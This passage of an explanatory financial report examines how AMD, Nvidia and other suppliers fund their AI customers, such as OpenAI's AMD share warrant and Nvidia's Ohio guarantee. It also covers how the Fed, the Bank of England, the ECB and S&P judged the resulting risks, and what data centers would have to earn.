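Ian Cutress, an analyst at the research firm More than Moore, estimated that the deal was worth about $90 billion to AMD, according to GamesBeat. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt. The table compares this with the value of OpenAI's shares, assuming it receives the same number of shares for each gigawatt.

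| AMD share price | All 160 million shares | Shares per gigawatt | Share of the $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 | $26.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 29% |
| $300 | $48 billion | $8 billion | 53% |
| $600 | $96 billion | $16 billion | 107% |

OpenAI couldn't collect all the shares with AMD's share price at $165 or $300, because the last instalment requires a price of $600. It would get the full $96 billion only if it kept every share until the price reached $600.

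The warrant resembles a discount because OpenAI earns the shares by buying chips. At $300 a share, OpenAI would pay AMD $15 billion for a gigawatt of chips and receive shares worth $8 billion, reducing the real cost to $7 billion. AMD gives up no cash. The discount comes at the expense of its other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

A discount given in shares can also help OpenAI pay for more chips, because it can sell the shares or borrow against them. OpenAI receives no shares until it deploys the first gigawatt, so it needs other money to begin. After that, the shares it receives for one gigawatt can help pay for the next, much as Nvidia's instalments would have done under the original OpenAI plan.

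AMD had good reasons to offer such generous terms. Analysts expected it to have about $33 billion in revenue in 2025, so $90 billion would be nearly three years' worth. A large order from OpenAI could also persuade other companies to try AMD's chips. If AMD's shares reached $600, its existing shareholders would gain about $700 billion, more than seven times what OpenAI's shares would be worth. But if the share price rose mainly for other reasons, such as sales to other customers, AMD would have given OpenAI more in shares than it received for the hardware.

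### How AMD's deal differs from Nvidia's

Nvidia supports OpenAI by paying cash for a stake in it, while AMD gives OpenAI some of its own shares. Nvidia's stake could turn out to be worth more or less than Nvidia paid, and if OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose its whole investment. AMD would lose future orders but has no stake in OpenAI to write off, though it can't take back shares that OpenAI has already earned.

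AMD's discount should also reduce its reported revenue. Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer as an incentive to buy generally subtracts their estimated value at the time of the grant from its sales. AMD's estimate would have been far below $96 billion, since nobody knew whether its share price would reach $600. Nvidia doesn't subtract its investments from revenue because it receives shares in return, though any overpayment for them would also count as a discount.

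The AMD deal supports the view that OpenAI wanted the computing anyway and that suppliers were competing for its orders. It doesn't prove that OpenAI would have bought as much without their help. OpenAI can spend Nvidia's investment on AMD chips, or sell AMD shares to buy Nvidia chips, so each company's support may increase the other's sales. Each also stands to lose more if OpenAI runs out of money.

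### Other suppliers

CoreWeave used a smaller version of AMD's method. Before CoreWeave went public, it gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares, according to a Bloomberg article that Smith quoted. The shares were worth less than 2% of the $22.4 billion of computing that OpenAI had agreed by September 2025 to buy from CoreWeave.

AMD has since made a similar deal with Meta. Meta can pay for chips from its advertising profits, so it has less need for AMD's shares as a source of funding. The shares make more sense as a discount, and the shares in AMD's deal with OpenAI may partly be a discount too.

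Google invested in Anthropic, a customer that trains its models on Google's chips. Google rents out those chips through its own cloud service, so Anthropic pays Google directly, whereas money that Nvidia invests in Anthropic usually passes through a cloud company before reaching Nvidia. Google's revenue could therefore rise sooner after an investment. But Google also has to build and run the data centers, so it earns the money over years instead of booking a sale when the chips ship.

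Cisco is also funding a buyer again, this time through equity. It and AMD planned to take minority stakes in a joint venture with Humain, a Saudi startup. The venture would start with 100 megawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia and could grow to 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, so the venture should depend much less on its suppliers' money than the carriers did in 2000.

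## How analysts, rating agencies and regulators judged the pattern

In November 2026, central banks in the US, the UK and the euro area warned about how companies pay for AI data centers. Their main concern was who would lose money if AI earned less than expected, and whether anyone could work that out in advance. Defenders of the deals argue that demand for AI is real and that the largest technology companies are rich enough to absorb the losses. Both sides rely on forecasts, because Nvidia's sales don't show how much people will eventually pay to use AI.

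### Does the funding create extra demand?

US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech on November 16 that large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips held more than $100 billion of investments in language-model developers and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The developers and start-ups used the money to buy or rent chips and computing from their investors. Barr said the investments were small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the recipients, which would eventually need paying customers to replace the suppliers' money.

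If the funding is essential, some recipients would have bought less without it. But Barr's $100 billion total is less than Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter, and companies built up these stakes over several years. The total also includes investments by cloud companies, some of which sell computing on their own chips. Borrowing can still multiply the effect on Nvidia's sales, as it does for GPU cloud companies.

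Jan Frederik Slijkerman, the ING strategist, told DW in August that he did not see the deals as "financial engineering". He said they made strategic sense because they helped companies reach more customers and sped up AI adoption. Gary Tan of Allspring likewise argued that new technology can spread faster when chipmakers, model developers and users have the same incentives. ING, a bank, and Allspring, which manages investors' money, both have some interest in a lasting boom.

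Accepting this defense means accepting part of the critics' point. If supplier funding speeds up adoption, customers are buying chips sooner, or buying more of them, than they otherwise would. Slijkerman mainly disagrees with critics such as Jay Goldberg, who saw "bubble-like behavior" in Nvidia's original OpenAI plan, about what happens later. The funding will have brought useful investment forward if AI companies go on to earn enough from users, but otherwise it will have helped pay for data centers that nobody needed. Slijkerman accepted that some companies may disappoint, but thought "genuine demand" supported the investment as a whole.

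Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a large shareholder, has far more at stake in the answer than either of them. He replied to critics of the Ohio guarantee that OpenAI would pay the lease. That reply depends on the same forecast, because OpenAI needs much higher revenue to pay it.

Hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-center products, which is the best evidence that most of the company's sales don't depend on its own money. That evidence is becoming a little weaker. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculated that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet more than quadrupled in five years, passing $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it above $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

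Borrowing by these companies doesn't make their purchases circular. If Microsoft sells a bond to a pension fund and spends the money on chips, Nvidia has not funded the sale. But Nvidia's strongest customers can now keep spending at this rate only if investors stay confident in AI.

### Who would bear the losses?

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 was the first in at least two years with a section on how companies finance data centers. It described how trouble at an AI company could reach investors who have never dealt with it. A large technology company signs a long lease, or guarantees a weaker company's debts, and a developer funds construction by borrowing against that promise. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders then buy the riskier parts of the debt, Lichtenberg reported.

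The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private credit funds and utilities. This figure is not an estimate of what they could lose, since some of those borrowers are among the safest companies in the world. But debt for advanced computing is growing quickly. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of it in 2026 by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023.

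Barr was less worried about direct losses. He said debt still played a limited part in the boom, and that the largest banks had enough capital to help stop losses from spreading. He also said the big cloud companies had not yet spent or borrowed as much in total as telecom companies did in the cycle that began in 1995. According to 樊, the Fed expected investment to outpace the telecom boom soon, and noted that strong cash flow had reduced the cloud companies' need to borrow "at least until this year".

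The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been even calmer in April 2026. It warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and reduce the value of companies that had come to rely on circular financing, but judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". At that time, four months before Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee, its guarantees for other companies came to a few billion dollars.

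By November, the Bank of England was more concerned. It said AI financing was increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another, according to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The ECB did not think euro-area banks had large direct exposures to a fall in the price of AI assets, but warned that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks.

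Barr's main example of how losses could spread was hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily to buy many kinds of assets. The Fed found that their borrowing was at its highest since its data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds had done most of it. If AI shares fell sharply, these funds might have to sell other assets quickly to repay their lenders, which would push prices down and force more sales. This could happen even if Nvidia paid every guarantee in full and no AI developer went bankrupt.

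In the commentary *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Financial Times columnist Foroohar (2026) considers what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. The image of a tower that can fall when one block is removed fits OpenAI better than most of the companies Nvidia has funded. If Mistral or Poolside failed, Nvidia would lose its investment and a small customer, but if OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose money on its shares in the company, the Ohio guarantee and its support for CoreWeave all at once.

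The wider economy could suffer even if the financial system remained stable. Barr said disappointing returns on AI could slow growth because companies would cut investment and spending, and consumers would spend less too. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecoms. If half of this investment stopped, spending would fall by about 1.8% of GDP, but US output would fall by less because the US imports many of the chips.

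The Fed supervises banks rather than chipmakers, and Barr advised banks to keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said the same day that its staff had started to model several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

### Do the accounts show investors enough?

The Fed's most widely quoted estimate was that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. Barr expected the seven companies' recorded debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026.

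Very little of the $3 trillion is customer funding. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculated the figure from the seven companies' filings and found a total of $3.18 trillion.

| Type of obligation, mid-2026 | Total | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
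| Guarantees and backstops for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Guarantees made up about 4% of the total. The rest was mostly money the seven companies had promised to pay for their own buildings, equipment and energy. It included Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, which don't help Nvidia's customers pay.

Nvidia quickly went from being one of the smallest guarantors in the group to the largest. In July it accounted for $3.5 billion of the guarantees, or 3%. The Ohio deal in August raised the seven companies' total to $220 billion and Nvidia's share to almost half.

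Cape Fear Advisors holds none of these companies' shares directly, but it uses Anthropic's Claude in its work, and four of the seven companies have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. It discloses this and cites public sources for its figures.

The $3 trillion is an imperfect guide to possible losses. It adds up payments due over several decades without discounting the later ones to today's value, and the Fed cautions that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt. It can also include two obligations on the same building. At its Louisiana campus, for example, Meta has promised both to pay rent and to make up any shortfall in the buildings' value when the lease ends. But the total leaves out companies beyond the seven, so it excludes OpenAI's rent in Ohio and the money SB Energy will borrow to build the site.

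Cape Fear Advisors, an outside firm, rebuilt the total from public filings, which is good evidence that the accounts contain a lot of the necessary information. But an investor has to read the notes of seven companies that describe similar promises in different ways, and even after doing this, the firm could not tell exactly which contracts the Fed had counted. Nvidia also redacted many of the terms of the Ohio guarantee and doesn't disclose how much it sells to the companies it invests in.

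The accounting rules can also delay warnings to investors. Meta said it recorded no liability for its Louisiana guarantee because payments "are not probable". If a company records a liability only once it will probably have to pay, the guarantee appears on the balance sheet when a loss is already close. Until then, investors have little help in estimating the chance of default.

Barr warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors can't tell which companies an OpenAI default would hurt, they may sell shares in all of them. The ECB attributed the opacity partly to interlinked ownership and to companies' commitments to buy from and finance each other. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the new financing structures let companies raise more money but also "obscure contingent obligations", or payments due only if something goes wrong. The Fed,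 the ECB and Van Nieuwerburgh all found the risks hard to see, though they disagreed about their size or did not try to measure it.

### What markets and S&P made of it

Bond investors were still fairly relaxed in the early fall of 2026. The Fed reported that spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the US government, were below their long-run median. Spreads for investment-grade companies had hardly changed since the spring, and those for riskier companies had risen slightly.

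Investors were also buying far more AI debt. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The Fed put advanced computing's share at 31%, but it appears to count more types of borrower and to compare them only with nonfinancial companies.

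Despite these spreads, investors had shown some worry about Nvidia's own promises in July, when the price of insuring its debt jumped on reports of the Ohio guarantee. The Fed's data also ended on October 28, just before share prices fell sharply. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, The Next Web reported, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

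It is hard to tell how much of the fall in share prices was due to concern about circular financing. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI and what they would earn from it, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-center construction. Huang's resignation on November 12 was a separate problem for Nvidia. Later that month, the Bank of England concluded that share prices still looked too high by some measures.

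The Fed had also asked 23 people at banks, investment funds and advisory firms about risks to the financial system. In the fall, 20 of them (87%) named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers covered high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and complex financing. The survey shows that professionals had become much more nervous about AI, but it doesn't show that they blamed suppliers for funding their customers.

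In late November, S&P Global Ratings warned that it might downgrade Nvidia, citing governance. *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade* (Morales, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "board members may have compromised their independence". Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks after the resignation.

The S&P warning was therefore not a judgment on customer financing, but a downgrade would make Nvidia's guarantees worth a little less to the companies that borrow against them. One small downgrade would probably make little difference, because Nvidia's credit would remain much stronger than that of OpenAI or most GPU cloud companies.

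### How much would users have to pay?

Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue in the October quarter shows that customers are taking delivery of an enormous number of chips. CoreWeave reported high rents even for older chips, which suggests that most of the chips delivered are in use. But a startup can rent chips with investors' money, so neither the revenue nor the rents show that people who use AI are paying enough to cover its cost.

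A rough calculation shows about how much they would have to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with about two-thirds for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power infrastructure. The table assumes that the buildings last 20 years and that the owner wants to recover the cost in equal yearly payments, with a return on the money not yet recovered. It shows how much the campus must earn each year before paying for electricity and staff.

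| How long the equipment lasts | At a 7% return | At a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.7 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 5 years | $8.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 7 years | $6.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

If the equipment lasts five years and the return is 7%, the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would have to earn about $34 billion a year, or roughly $41 billion to $50 billion at Nvidia's higher estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the US by 2032, which would have to earn about $1.5 trillion a year at the lower cost per gigawatt.

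Some of this money can come from sources other than people who pay for a chatbot. Meta can use its chips to sell more advertising, and other companies can use AI to cut costs. But the data centers can't pay for themselves unless the money comes from somewhere other than investors.

Tan told DW that rising interest rates were a bigger danger to AI companies than a shortage of capital, because most of their profits lie far in the future. The table suggests that chip life has a larger effect than interest rates on what a data center must charge. Raising the required return from 7% to 10% adds about 11% to the yearly cost, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to three adds 47%. Tan's argument is stronger for companies like CoreWeave, which have thin margins and large debts to refinance.

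Nvidia could keep some large customers going for years if their revenue is late. Its share purchases in the nine months to October 2026 came to $58.1 billion, or about $77 billion a year. If all of that went to data center costs, it could cover nearly 10 gigawatts at $8 billion each. That is more than twice the first stage of the Ohio site but only about a twentieth of the 183 gigawatts, so users or other investors would have to pay for the rest.
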